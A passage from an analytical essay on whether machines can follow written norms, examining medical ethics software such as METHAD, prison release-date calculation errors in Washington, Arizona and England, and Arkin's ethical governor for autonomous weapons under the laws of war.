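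Their second criticism is that the method treats autonomy as a number that enough benefit could outweigh. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison to please 10,000 shareholders. They argue that to forbid this, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, but only at −2 if there were one shareholder. This would be a serious problem for a machine that only added up its scores. But Anderson and Anderson write that they had proved fixed weights could not capture how the duties relate, which is one reason they used rules with several clauses. Under the principle MedEthEx learned, no amount of benefit justifies challenging a fully autonomous refusal. The criticism does show that someone has to make sure every new principle contains a limit like this, and the reminder robot's principle does not appear to contain one.

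Hooker and Kim also deny that emailing a supervisor violates a patient's autonomy. They think a person violates someone's autonomy only by interfering with her plans, and the patient may want the supervisor not to know without having any plan that the email would stop. If the email would make her lose a privilege, they propose that the institution send it only if she agreed to this when she was admitted, understood the consequences and had a realistic alternative. A machine could apply that rule fairly easily if it had a record of her consent. But their definition of autonomy seems too narrow for a hospital. A patient who asks staff not to tell her sister about her diagnosis may have no plans that the news would disrupt, but most people would still think that telling the sister overrode a decision that was hers to make.

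### METHAD

MedEthEx covered one type of dilemma, but Meier and colleagues wanted a system that could advise on many, including abortion, treatment of children and the withdrawal of life support. Users of their program, METHAD, answer 20 questions about a case, such as how likely the treatment is to extend the patient's life and whether the patient has capacity. The answers feed into a network of 21 nodes. Some nodes represent facts about the case and others represent autonomy, beneficence and nonmaleficence. The nodes influence one another through 54 weighted connections until the network settles on a number from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

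METHAD learned its weights from 69 cases, most of them from textbooks. When the source did not recommend an answer, the team's ethicists supplied the one that a clinical ethics committee would most likely give. The training software began with random sets of weights, kept those whose results came closest to these answers and combined them into new sets over many generations.

The team repeatedly trained METHAD on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest. It agreed with the textbook or the ethicists in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the unseen cases. Agreement on unseen cases varied widely by topic. It was 60% for futile treatment and only 27% for mental health, although there were just three mental health cases in total.

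METHAD's most revealing mistake was that it consistently scored treatment 0.3 to 0.6 too high when competent patients refused treatment that would help them greatly, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood. In most of its training cases, a large benefit with few side effects had been a good reason to treat, and it had not learned that a competent patient's refusal overrides this. The team added variations in which autonomy decided the outcome, and METHAD then reached 92% on unseen cases of refusal.

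This supports the codes-first argument against its rivals. Meier and colleagues note that patients with full capacity have a legal right to refuse treatment, and they use a rule to this effect as an example of what a programmer could write by hand. They chose a network because clinical cases involve too many interacting factors for a manageable set of rules. That may be true of the difficult cases, but one line of code would have handled a competent adult's refusal correctly from the start. The network learned to do so only after the team noticed the error.

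Meier and colleagues left justice out of METHAD because health systems disagree about what counts as a fair distribution, and they did not want to build in one country's answer. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues respond in *Automating Justice* (2022), whose subtitle describes the task as "An Ethical Responsibility of Computational Bioethics". Organ allocation suggests that a hospital could include justice if a public body had first settled what it required. *The AI Needed for Ethical Decision Making Does Not Exist* (2022), another commentary, criticises METHAD for defining its problem poorly and questions whether its training data are representative and whether anyone can program its ethical framework.

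Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, raise the deeper objection that METHAD can copy an ethics committee but has no way to improve on one, because its only evidence of the right answer is what ethicists said. A program can become better than radiologists at finding lung cancer because its training includes early scans in which doctors missed a tumour that later tests confirmed. METHAD has no comparable test to show where the ethicists were wrong. They also think that the training cases were rather obvious, so what METHAD learned from them may not carry over to a case in which doctors must decide whether three months of painful intensive care are worth a tiny chance of an acceptable life for a child.

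They still see a use for METHAD. A committee that disagrees with it can check how much weight the algorithm gave each principle and explain why the committee would weigh them differently. Pooling the verdicts of many committees might also reduce the effect of any one committee's mistakes. Both suggestions seem sensible, and neither requires METHAD to decide anything. Meier and colleagues also do not intend it to work unsupervised in the foreseeable future.

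### Language models and altered cases

Language models can process a clinical case written in ordinary prose, so nobody has to turn it into scores first. *Towards Assessing Medical Ethics from Knowledge to Practice* (2025) tested models on 3,648 questions based on the four principles. Some were multiple-choice questions from textbooks, and others asked for open-ended answers about cases. The models did much better at showing knowledge of the principles than at applying them, and most did especially poorly on dilemmas about beneficence.

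In *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025), Shelly Soffer, Eyal Klang and colleagues tested language models on familiar cases in which they had changed a crucial fact. In the usual version of one case, parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds, and doctors consider overriding them. In the changed version the parents agreed to the transfusion, but several models still recommended overriding their refusal.

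METHAD had recommended treating patients whose refusal should have been decisive. In both experiments, the software followed the usual pattern for that type of case and gave too little weight to the deciding fact. Newer models may make this mistake less often, but a consent rule that first checks whether anyone has refused avoids it if the record is correct.

### Where written norms are enough

In hospitals, the codes-first argument holds for dose limits and for allocation formulas whose weights a public body has set and whose inputs somebody has checked. It also holds for the part of consent law that determines whose decision counts. It does not hold for assessing capacity or for the four principles. MedEthEx and METHAD depended on people to score the duties or answer questions about the patient, and on ethicists to supply the right answers. Both are therefore better described as records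 of expert judgement than as machines that work without it.

A hospital using both kinds of software would do well to run the written rules first. If a competent adult has refused a transfusion, the program should report that the refusal stands. The hospital would consult an adviser like METHAD only when the rules left the decision open, and the ethics committee could review the factors behind its advice before deciding for itself.

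## Prisons: release dates, custody rules and the use of force

The codes-first argument seems stronger for prisons than for hospitals. Legislators, courts and international bodies have written norms for almost everything that happens in prisons, and many of these norms contain numbers. Working out a release date is arithmetic. The Nelson Mandela Rules limit solitary confinement using both numbers and a phrase that takes judgement to apply. The norm on force contains no numbers and allows officers to use only as much as is strictly necessary.

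### Working out a release date

To calculate a release date, a machine needs the length of each sentence, the way the sentences combine, the time the prisoner has already spent in custody and the credits she has earned. Sentences can be concurrent, meaning they overlap, or consecutive, meaning one starts when another ends. Prisoners can shorten the time they have left by earning credits for good behaviour or for attending classes.

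A hypothetical prisoner has two consecutive sentences, 420 days for a drug offence and then 280 days for burglary, for a total of 700 days. She earns one day of credit for every six days she serves, so every six days in prison take seven off the total. She therefore serves 600 days and earns 100. If the sentences were concurrent, only the longer one would matter, and she would serve 360 days.

On day 240, a new law raises the rate to three days of credit for every seven served. These are Arizona's rates before and after a 2019 law, according to StateScoop's *Software glitch keeps Arizona inmates eligible for release behind bars*. By then she has earned 40 days, which leaves 420 of her 700. At the new rate she needs 294 more days in prison to clear them, so she goes home on day 534. But legislators may have meant the new rate to cover the days she had already served, or to cover drug offences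 and not burglary:

| Where the new rate applies | Day of release |
|---|---|
| Neither sentence | 600 |
| Both sentences, from the day the law changes | 534 |
| Both sentences, including days already served | 490 |
| Drug sentence only, from the day the law changes | 578 |
| Drug sentence only, including days already served | 534 |

All five answers are easy to compute, but somebody has to decide which one the law requires. The order of the prison sentences can also change the answer. If she had served the burglary sentence first, she would have finished it on day 240, and the fourth answer would be 534 instead of 578. Under Arizona's actual law, the answer would probably be 600. Gizmodo's *Software bug keeps Arizona prisoners behind bars* describes the law as covering people convicted solely on certain drug charges, so her burglary conviction would exclude her.

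In England and Wales, the Sentencing Act 2026 lets people serving standard fixed-term sentences leave after a third of the term instead of half, as IBTimes UK's *Britain's Prison Crisis Deepens as 650 More Inmates Are Set Free* reports. Many already qualified at 40% under a 2024 scheme, so release dates already followed more than one rule. The government is releasing people in waves by sentence length. It excluded sentences for rape, serious child sex offences and grooming, which cut the number of people it expected to free over the next year from 6,000 to about 5,000. Hewson (2026), in *PRT comment*, quotes the head of the Prison Reform Trust, a charity, as saying that such exemptions disrupted the careful planning the change needed.

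### Washington and Arizona

In July 2002 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state had to count good-behaviour credits that prisoners had earned in county jails. According to the Washington Governor's Office, the corrections department changed its software to comply, but the new code put the steps of the calculation in the wrong order and gave some prisoners too much credit. These prisoners all had sentence enhancements, which are extra terms for things like using a firearm.

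A simplified example shows why the order of the calculation matters. Suppose a robber gets 36 months plus a 12-month enhancement, and good behaviour can take a third off the 36 months but nothing off the enhancement. He should serve 24 months plus 12, or 36 in total. A program that adds the two terms before taking off a third will release him after 32 months.

The error affected about 3% of the prisoners released over 13 years, and the median prisoner left 49 days early, according to Northwest News Network's *3200 Washington inmates released early*. The usually cited total of more than 3,000 is probably too high, because about 23% of the people under review from 2011 to 2015 had not been affected, according to the Washington Department of Corrections' *DOC releases all offender names*. Jenkins's *'Incompetence' And 'Inexplicable Failure' Led To Early Release Of Inmates* reports that the early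 releases resulted in two deaths.

The court's ruling was clear enough, so the fault lay first in the code and, after 2012, in the failure to fix it. The Washington State Senate (2016) found that a crime victim's parent discovered the problem that year and alerted the department. HeraldNet's *Internal review sheds light on role of AG in early release* (2016) reports that a government lawyer then told officials they did not need to recalculate every sentence by hand, because a software update was coming soon. The update took three years. Once the error became public, staff calculated the dates by hand until programmers had repaired the software.

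In Arizona, the problem arose because the corrections department did not update its software when the law changed the rate at which prisoners earned credit toward release, although employees warned senior officials. Staff tried to do the calculations by hand. Whistleblowers told the radio station KJZZ that hundreds of people were still in prison after they had become eligible for release. According to Gizmodo, the department did not deny that the software could not handle the new credits.

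A clerk who misunderstands a rule gets some files wrong until a colleague notices, but in Washington one mistake in the code affected every prisoner of a certain kind for 13 years. However, the department could search for everyone the mistake might have affected, which is much harder when many clerks have each made different mistakes.

### Federal credits and the start of the clock

Under the First Step Act of 2018, many American federal prisoners can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they successfully take part in approved programmes or activities. Some prisoners disputed a Bureau of Prisons regulation that let them start earning credit only when they arrived at their assigned prison. A federal sentence legally begins earlier, once the prisoner is in custody awaiting transport there, and he may wait for weeks in a local jail. In *Yufenyuy v. Warden* (2023), a federal court in New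 Hampshire held that the regulation conflicted with the statute.

The fault here lay in a regulation that an agency had written to put another rule into practice. A program that had accurate data and followed the regulation perfectly would still have given the prisoner too little credit.

### Mistaken releases in England and Wales

Prisons in England and Wales recorded 262 mistaken releases in the year to March 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *Prisoner Releases in Error* (2026). The Ministry of Justice's *Releases in Error* (2026) gives 179 for the following year.

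In the best-known case, in October 2025, a manager let Hadush Kebatu out of the gate of a prison in Chelmsford, although a form in his file had the "Not for Release" box ticked. Kebatu was serving 12 months for sexual offences and was due to leave for an immigration removal centre. The mistake had nothing to do with calculating his release date. *Independent Review into Releases in Error* (Owens, 2026), the inquiry the government ordered afterwards, recounts that Kebatu went back to the gate and said he should have been collected for deportation. According to an internal investigation, staff told him to go to the train station.

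Owens describes other cases in which the data were wrong. One prisoner left early because nobody had acted on a court order, sent to a prison mailbox, for another 45 days in custody. In another, a court clerk recorded a prison sentence as non-custodial, and the man was free for 255 days. Real World Data Science's *Data Quality Under the Lens* (2026) attributes most of the mistaken releases to poor data quality.

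At least one group of releases came from a fault in the rule. The 2024 early-release scheme excluded people in custody for breaching a restraining order. But 38 of them were held under an offence that had since been repealed, and prisons released them early. The government corrected this by amending the legislation. A machine that applied the exclusion word for word might well have released them too, because the drafters had missed this case. Premise 2 of the codes-first argument assumes that drafters can avoid such gaps.

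Owens also found that the guidance could not keep up with changes in law and policy. Between March 2023 and November 2025, prison offices had to implement 20 changes intended to relieve overcrowding.

The government proposed several AI tools in response. A "smart inbox" sends court documents to the right prison. In early testing at one London prison, it found 15 misdirected warrants a day. An alias checker looks for prisoners recorded under more than one name, and a chatbot answers staff's questions about sentencing policy. The Ministry of Justice said that by April 2026 the smart inbox was in use at every reception prison (the kind that takes people straight from court) and staff had begun to deploy tools for detecting aliases. Owens reported in February that developers were still refining the chatbot, which the ministry's April response does not mention.

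The inbox and the alias checker help to establish the facts (premise 4), but none of these tools sets release dates. Owens calls the tools "sticking plasters" and thinks courts, prisons and police need systems that can exchange data. The ministry plans to have court data flowing directly into prisoners' records within two years.

### How clerks compare

Prison clerks in England and Wales work under poor conditions. In November 2025, only about 70% of those in post had completed their sentence calculation training. At one prison, the inbox for court documents received more than 60 emails in two hours.

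Officials rechecked 386 releases that they had believed to be correct and found errors in 16, or about 4%. Two people had left early, and prisons had unlawfully held the other 14 too long. Owens warns that the sample is too limited to give a reliable rate of mistaken releases. Errors were much more common in Louisiana, where the US Department of Justice found in 2023 that the state had held more than a quarter of the people it released in early 2022 past their release dates. The department blamed slow and outdated procedures.

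England's Calculate Release Dates Service, introduced in 2024, is reported to be 99.996% accurate. This figure is based only on reported bugs, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. It also covers only the calculation, whereas the 4% covers mistakes from every cause. Owens had seen no persuasive evidence that the service was reducing errors, because its results are only as accurate as the data staff enter.

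Even so, software should do the arithmetic. It applies the rules the same way every time, and clerks could spend the time they save looking for missing warrants. Legislators could make release dates easier for both clerks and software to calculate by simplifying the rules. Owens recommends that courts give sentences only in days and weeks, because months and years vary in length.

### Risk scores are not norms

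COMPAS, a program that some American courts use, turns a defendant's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire into a score from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of reoffending. It does not itself decide how long someone spends in prison. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of the black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of the white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

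Both sides were arguing about predictions. A release date has a correct answer under the law, which anyone with the file and the rules can check, but a risk score for one person has no such answer. If 60% of people with a score of 8 reoffend, a man with that score who never commits another crime doesn't show that the score was wrong. A judge or legislator still has to decide whether a 60% risk justifies keeping someone in prison.

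The evidence against COMPAS therefore has little bearing on whether a machine can follow a prison code, and an accurate release-date calculator is likewise no reason to trust risk scores.

A written rule can still depend on a prediction. Federal prisoners whom the government rates as minimum or low risk can earn 15 days of credit for every 30 days of participation, instead of 10. In January 2022 NPR reported that about 14,000 federal prisoners had been in the wrong risk category. A computer program could do the arithmetic correctly and still give those prisoners the wrong credit. The kidney ranking similarly treated a flawed estimate of kidney function as a fact.

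### Solitary confinement

A machine could fairly easily apply the numerical parts of the Nelson Mandela Rules' limits on solitary confinement. It could use sensors on the cell door to check whether a prisoner spends 22 hours a day inside, and a calendar to check when the 15 consecutive days are up.

The word "consecutive" leaves a loophole. A prison could move a man to an ordinary cell on the fifteenth day, return him to isolation the next day and start counting again. New York closed it in its own law by adding a second limit of 20 days in any 60. A machine can apply that limit just as easily, so drafters can repair this fault by adding another number.

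The definition of solitary confinement includes the unclear phrase "meaningful human contact", which a numerical threshold would not clarify. According to guidance published in 2017 by experts who met at the University of Essex, the contact should be direct, face to face and more than fleeting, and should allow for empathy. Prison routines alone, such as a guard delivering meals, do not count, but a machine would still need information about what happened during a longer visit. If it counted any two-hour visit as meaningful, a prison could comply by having an officer sit in the cell without conversing with the prisoner.

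The Mandela Rules also forbid solitary confinement for prisoners whose disabilities it would worsen. A health worker would have to assess this without taking part in imposing the punishment. A machine could safely apply the time limits, but it should not certify that a prisoner had enough human contact.

### Force and robot guards

Under the Mandela Rules, prison staff may use force only in self-defence, to stop an attempted escape, or against physical resistance to a lawful order, and must use no more than is strictly necessary. For example, a prisoner ordered to move to another wing might grip the frame of his cell door and refuse to let go. A camera could show that he is resisting, but a machine would also have to determine whether the order was lawful and whether force was strictly necessary. Necessity depends on what would happen without force, which a camera cannot record. An officer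 the prisoner trusts might persuade him in ten minutes, or he might use the time to find a weapon.

A robot would have an advantage over a frightened officer because it would not need to defend itself and so could wait. But it would still need to recognise when waiting put another prisoner in danger.

The best-known robot guards left decisions about the use of force to people. South Korean researchers planned a month-long trial of three of them at a prison in Pohang in 2012. The four-wheeled robots stood about 1.5 metres tall and were designed to patrol the corridors, using cameras and software meant to detect violent or suicidal behaviour. They would alert human officers and let prisoners talk to those officers remotely. The developers do not seem to have published an evaluation, and even a successful trial would have shown only that robots could detect trouble.

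### Contesting a decision from a cell

In October 2024 the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that promotes human rights, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI in prisons and probation. It asks governments to use AI to assist staff rather than replace them, and to give people affected by AI decisions a way to complain and get human review. The tools that England and Wales introduced in 2026 are broadly consistent with it, since staff still approve each release. Following the recommendation will be harder once data flows from courts to prisons as planned, because staff who no longer enter the data may find it harder to explain a release date to a prisoner who disputes it.

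Prisoners are badly placed to dispute a mistake because they usually have no internet access, may have no lawyer, and depend on the prison for the records they need. Staff may not believe a prisoner even when he is right, as happened to Kebatu at the gate. People released early have little reason to complain, and in Washington it was a victim's parent who raised the alarm. England's regular statistics on mistaken releases do not include people held too long, who have every reason to complain.

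What a prisoner can contest depends on the kind of norm. A release-date program could print every sentence, credit and rule it used, and the prisoner or a lawyer could check them line by line. Risk scores can be much less open. When Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing, the developer treated its method as a trade secret, and in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using the scores with written warnings. With solitary confinement, the dispute may be about what happened in the cell, and a program that relies on a log kept by officers will repeat their version of events.

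Courts can correct a wrong rule, but often too late. In 1996 an English prison calculated Michelle Evans's release date by a method that earlier judgments had approved. She challenged it and the court ruled that the method was wrong, but by then she had spent 59 days too long in prison. The House of Lords later upheld her £5,000 in damages, although the governor had followed the earlier judgments. A machine programmed with the accepted rule would have made the same mistake, and a person would still have had to argue that the rule was wrong.

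Most errors are too short for a court case. The English check found 14 people who had been kept in prison too long. Half were held for one extra day, and the longest delay was 12 days. They would probably have been home before anyone answered a complaint. Prisons could catch more of these errors by giving each prisoner a printed calculation of their release date well in advance, updating it whenever the law or the prisoner's record changes, and naming someone outside the prison who can check it.

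## The laws of war: encoding distinction, proportionality and protected places

Defenders of the codes-first argument mention the laws of war more often than any other code, because states have already negotiated the text and Arkin has built a program that applies part of it. They do so even though nobody can undo an attack on the wrong building, whereas a prison that holds someone too long can release and compensate them.

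### What the treaties require

Most of the rules on choosing targets come from the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but regards many of its central rules as binding custom.

Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction. The parties to a conflict must always distinguish between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and may attack only military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

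The rule of proportionality bans an attack, even on a military objective, if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

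Rules of engagement add further limits. A commander can forbid something the law allows, such as firing near a mosque, but cannot permit anything the law forbids.

All these duties fall on people. But Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further approval, so its operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. An operator who doesn't know this cannot weigh the civilian harm of each attack. Either the weapon has to do some of the legal reasoning, or the operator has to confine it to places where little is needed.

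### How the ethical governor works

In 2009 Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan presented a prototype program that could do some of this reasoning. They called it an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running at a safe speed. The governor checks each attack proposed by the rest of the robot's software, and either allows it, changes how the robot would carry it out, or blocks it.

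The prototype records whether each norm is a prohibition or an obligation, where it comes from, what it means in plain English, whether it is switched on, and under what condition it applies. The laws of war belong in long-term memory, which nobody can change without two-key authorisation. The rules of engagement for the current mission go into short-term memory.

Someone must first have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. The governor then works through five steps:

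1. Perception software classifies the target and attaches a certainty score. If the score is below the threshold for the mission, the governor blocks the attack.
2. The program turns the available facts into logical assertions, such as "the target is near a medical facility".
3. It compares these assertions with every active prohibition. If the condition of even one prohibition is true, it blocks the attack and reports which rule applied.
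4. If no prohibition applies, it looks for an obligation, meaning an order that requires force against this kind of target. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
5. It searches for a way of carrying out the attack that would do little harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if the remaining harm is too great for the importance of the target.

The governor requires an obligation to attack, not just permission, which is a useful safeguard. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack certain targets but don't require them to, so the obligation has to come from the mission's orders. A soldier who may lawfully shoot can decide not to, and the governor's requirement achieves something similar.

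To decide how much harm is too much, the governor uses a table. Someone gives the target a level of "military necessity" from 1 to 5, and the table sets a limit for each level:

| Military necessity | Most civilian harm tolerated |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin and his colleagues described two simulated missions. In one, an unmanned aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside the area where its orders allow attacks. The programmers had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the governor receives assertions that the target is a group of soldiers, identified with high confidence, near such a landmark. The governor blocks the attack because attacking cultural property is prohibited. In a similar case in Afghanistan in July 2006, American officers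 decided not to bomb a large group of suspected Taliban fighters whom a drone had photographed in a cemetery.

In the other mission, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition rules out the attack altogether, and the orders require force against enemy convoys. The governor rejects every way of attacking that would damage the hospital or the apartment building, then finds one that damages neither but might kill the people in the taxi. It permits this attack because the convoy has a necessity of 2, for which the table allows low civilian harm.

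Arkin and his colleagues called accurate identification of targets a major assumption of their research and described the values in the table as purely hypothetical. The simulations therefore show that the program can reach the intended conclusion if somebody supplies the right facts and an acceptable table.

The cemetery case also shows how far an encoding can drift from the law unnoticed. The law protects cultural property from attack, while the program bans attacks on anything near it. Enemy soldiers in an ordinary cemetery usually remain lawful targets, so the program is more cautious than the treaties. But it held fire because of the location and had no rule about funerals. If the soldiers had been burying their dead in an open field, none of the rules described would have stopped the attack. Sharkey's *Killing Made Easy* gives insurgents burying their dead as an example of when lethal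 force would be inappropriate.

### The missing exception for hospitals

The governor's rule on hospitals copies Article 18 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, under which civilian hospitals may "in no circumstances" be the object of attack. It leaves out the exception in Article 19, under which a hospital can lose its protection if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian duties, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. The enemy must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit wherever appropriate, and may attack only if the warning goes unheeded. Treating wounded soldiers does not count as a harmful act, and neither does keeping small arms taken from them and not yet handed over.

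The exception would be easy to add as a defeasible rule:

```
hospital:  x is a civilian hospital              =>  F attack(x)
misuse:    x is a civilian hospital,
           someone uses it for acts harmful
           to the enemy, and due warning
           has gone unheeded                     =>  P attack(x)

misuse > hospital
```

The permission lifts only the special ban on attacking hospitals. An attack would still have to satisfy every other rule, including proportionality.

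The drafters wrote the exception down, so premise 2 of the codes-first argument holds here. But applying the exception takes judgement. Suppose a sniper fires from the roof of a hospital with 200 patients. An hour's warning gives him plenty of time to leave, but gives the staff far too little to move patients out of intensive care. If the doctors ask him to go and he refuses, somebody has to decide whether the warning has gone unheeded and whether its time limit was reasonable.

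It would be a good rule of engagement for an army to leave the exception out of its machines and have a human decide whether a hospital has lost its protection. But the machines would then follow a simpler and stricter code than the one states negotiated. This falls short of defenders' claim that machines can follow written norms, including their exceptions.

The prohibition has a more dangerous weakness in the opposite direction, because it depends on the closed-world assumption. If nobody has recorded that a house now serves as a clinic, the governor treats it as an ordinary house and moves on to the next step. Article 52 of the First Protocol requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a house or school is not in military use. The governor must identify targets with enough certainty, but Arkin and his colleagues describe no comparable safeguard for the surrounding buildings.

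### Civilians who take part in fighting

Sharkey observes that programming a robot not to shoot civilians would be easy if anyone could give it a precise definition of "civilian". The First Protocol defines civilians as people outside certain categories of combatant and counts anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian, but Sharkey thinks this is useless to a computer.

He seems too pessimistic about the definition itself. A negative definition with a presumption for cases of doubt suits a defeasible rule well, because the machine can treat everyone as a civilian until it has evidence that they belong to one of the listed categories. The exception for civilians who take "a direct part in hostilities" is much harder to encode.

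In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, published guidance on when a civilian is taking a "direct part in hostilities". The civilian's act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or protected people or property, it must cause that harm directly, and it must be meant to support one side against the other. Under this test, a civilian who drives ammunition to fighters at the front line is taking a direct part, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. The two drivers could have identical trucks and cargoes, so a machine would have to know where each was going and what would happen to the ammunition there.

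Lawyers also disagree about when participation ends. Suppose a farmer who belongs to no armed group plants a bomb at night and works in his field the next morning. The ICRC's reading is that he is protected from attack again once he has returned home, although the police can still arrest him. The US Department of Defense holds that someone who does this repeatedly does not regain protection between attacks. A programmer would have to choose one of these readings, and the choice could decide whether the machine may kill the farmer in his field.

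The simulations avoided these questions because their targets were enemy troops and vehicles. Sharkey accepts that if all enemy fighters wore clearly marked uniforms, the problems might be similar to those of conventional bombardment. Horowitz argues in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016) that a machine used in a small area of a clear war zone may raise few special problems, but one that patrols in search of insurgents has to rely much more on its own ability to tell fighters from civilians. More than two dozen armed forces already have defensive systems that can fire automatically at incoming missiles when there are too many for a human operator to handle. These systems do not have to tell fighters from civilians, the hardest part of distinction, as long as they recognise missiles correctly.

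### Recognising surrender

If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor's procedure reclassifies him as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. For a target who has surrendered, this works only if other software has recognised the surrender.

Article 41 of the First Protocol protects a fighter who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It does not list the gestures that count as surrender. Soldiers can raise their hands or wave a white flag, but a tank crew may have to open the hatch first, and the enemy may mistake this for preparation to fire. The opposing side also has to tell a real surrender from a fake one, which fighters sometimes use to lure an enemy closer, although the law forbids it.

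In a 2015 article, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a weapon's inability to recognise surrender matters more when it has longer to search for targets. If a weapon strikes seconds after launch, its targets have almost no opportunity to surrender, so this inability need not rule it out. Nobody expects an artillery shell to recognise surrender. But a machine that searches for hours will meet people who have time to give up, and Sparrow expected such machines to remain controversial until they could recognise surrender reliably. This seems right, and it suggests that limiting how long a weapon can operate may do more good than a more sophisticated rule about surrender.

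One possible solution is an electronic surrender signal that machines can read easily. But a fighter without a transmitter has the same right to surrender, and armies would have to trust that enemy machines would not attack anyone sending the signal.

Soldiers do not always agree about surrender. According to US military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, the crew of an American helicopter in Iraq reported in 2007 that two men wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised the crew that people could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. Other lawyers have disputed this advice. A machine programmed with the first lawyer's advice would have applied it in every similar case.

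Soldiers can also be more merciful than the law requires. Horowitz gives the example of a soldier who spares a fighter who seems about to surrender. The fighter has not yet clearly expressed an intention to surrender, so he is still a lawful target, and a machine that followed its orders would kill him. A commander could write a stricter rule that protects anyone who puts down a weapon, but it would not cover a fighter who is still holding his rifle and looking for somewhere to drop it.

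### Deciding what is excessive

The treaties give no method for comparing civilian harm with military advantage. Sharkey writes that the phrase about excessive harm is "not a specification", because no known metric weighs the value of killing an insurgent against the lives of noncombatants, particularly children. He adds that the calculation must also allow for the chance that the intelligence is wrong and the target isn't there. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* similarly argued that proportionality requires human judgement case by case and that programmers cannot prepare a machine for every situation it might face.

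The governor handles precautions better than proportionality. When it chooses between ways of carrying out an attack, it often has to compare only the civilian harm each would cause. If one would probably kill five civilians and another two, the second is better, and nobody has to judge the convoy's military value. Software is well suited to this search if its estimates are good, and it can check many more options than an officer could.

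The table is meant to answer the harder question of whether killing two people is excessive, but its entries hide the judgements behind the answer. Someone has to decide which deaths count as "low" harm, how much harm each level of necessity justifies, and which level to assign the target. If a staff officer raises the convoy from level 2 to level 3, the permitted harm rises from low to medium, although nothing has changed for the people nearby.

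A fixed level can also become outdated during a mission. A convoy carrying ammunition for a dawn assault may be an important target at midnight. If the enemy cancels the assault at three in the morning, destroying the convoy brings much less advantage, but the governor will keep using the old level until somebody changes it. The treaty requires attackers to consider the "concrete and direct" advantage of the attack they are about to make.

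A defender of the codes-first argument could reply that human judgement is also rough. When an international tribunal tried a Bosnian Serb general in 2003, it asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Reasonable commanders can disagree under this test, so by MacIntosh's "good enough" standard a machine would need only to stay within the range of their decisions. But commanders stay within that range by responding to facts such as the cancelled assault, and a table with five levels would reflect those facts only if someone kept revising the levels.

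Armies already use numbers in targeting. According to Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon analyst, some strikes expected to kill 30 or more civilians during the 2003 invasion of Iraq needed the approval of the defence secretary or the president. The threshold determined who had to make the decision, and a strike expected to kill 29 civilians could still be unlawful. A machine could apply a threshold like this safely, because it would only have to refer cases to someone more senior.

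Numerical limits on civilian deaths are more dangerous when people treat them as permission. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that early in the war in Gaza the army had allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas fighter it targeted. The army replied that it assesses the proportionality of each strike individually. If the officers' account is accurate, people were using something very like the governor's table, and human involvement did not protect civilians.

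### Seeing and understanding

MacIntosh thought that establishing the facts would be harder for machines than following the norms. The governor is some evidence for this view. Checking its prohibitions takes only elementary logic, but the assertion that the software has identified the target correctly stands in for a problem that Arkin and his colleagues did not try to solve. Arkin later listed the "daunting problems remaining" in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, including recognizing combatants and turning treaties and battlefield ethics into a form that machines can use.

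However, the facts that matter most in war are often not visible. A camera can show two men digging beside a road at night, but not whether they are hiding a bomb or clearing an irrigation ditch before the heat of the day. Sharkey argues that distinguishing fighters in a guerrilla war requires understanding other people's intentions, and mentions children forced to carry empty rifles. Software has become far better at recognising objects since he wrote this, so it could probably identify the rifles, but it would be much harder to tell that they were empty and that the children were under duress. MacIntosh's distinction between facts and norms is therefore less clear than it seems, because a machine may need to understand people before it can establish the facts.

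Even if the software's certainty scores are accurate, a certainty threshold allows some attacks on civilians. Suppose the governor may attack only when its software is at least 95% certain that a target is a combatant. If it attacks 100 people who each score exactly 95%, about five will probably be civilians. The law requires attackers to treat people as civilians in case of doubt but doesn't state how much doubt is enough, so whoever sets the threshold decides how many mistakes to accept.

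People also misread facts. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's equipment had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack them. Arkin attributes this partly to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. He thinks robots need not have this tendency.

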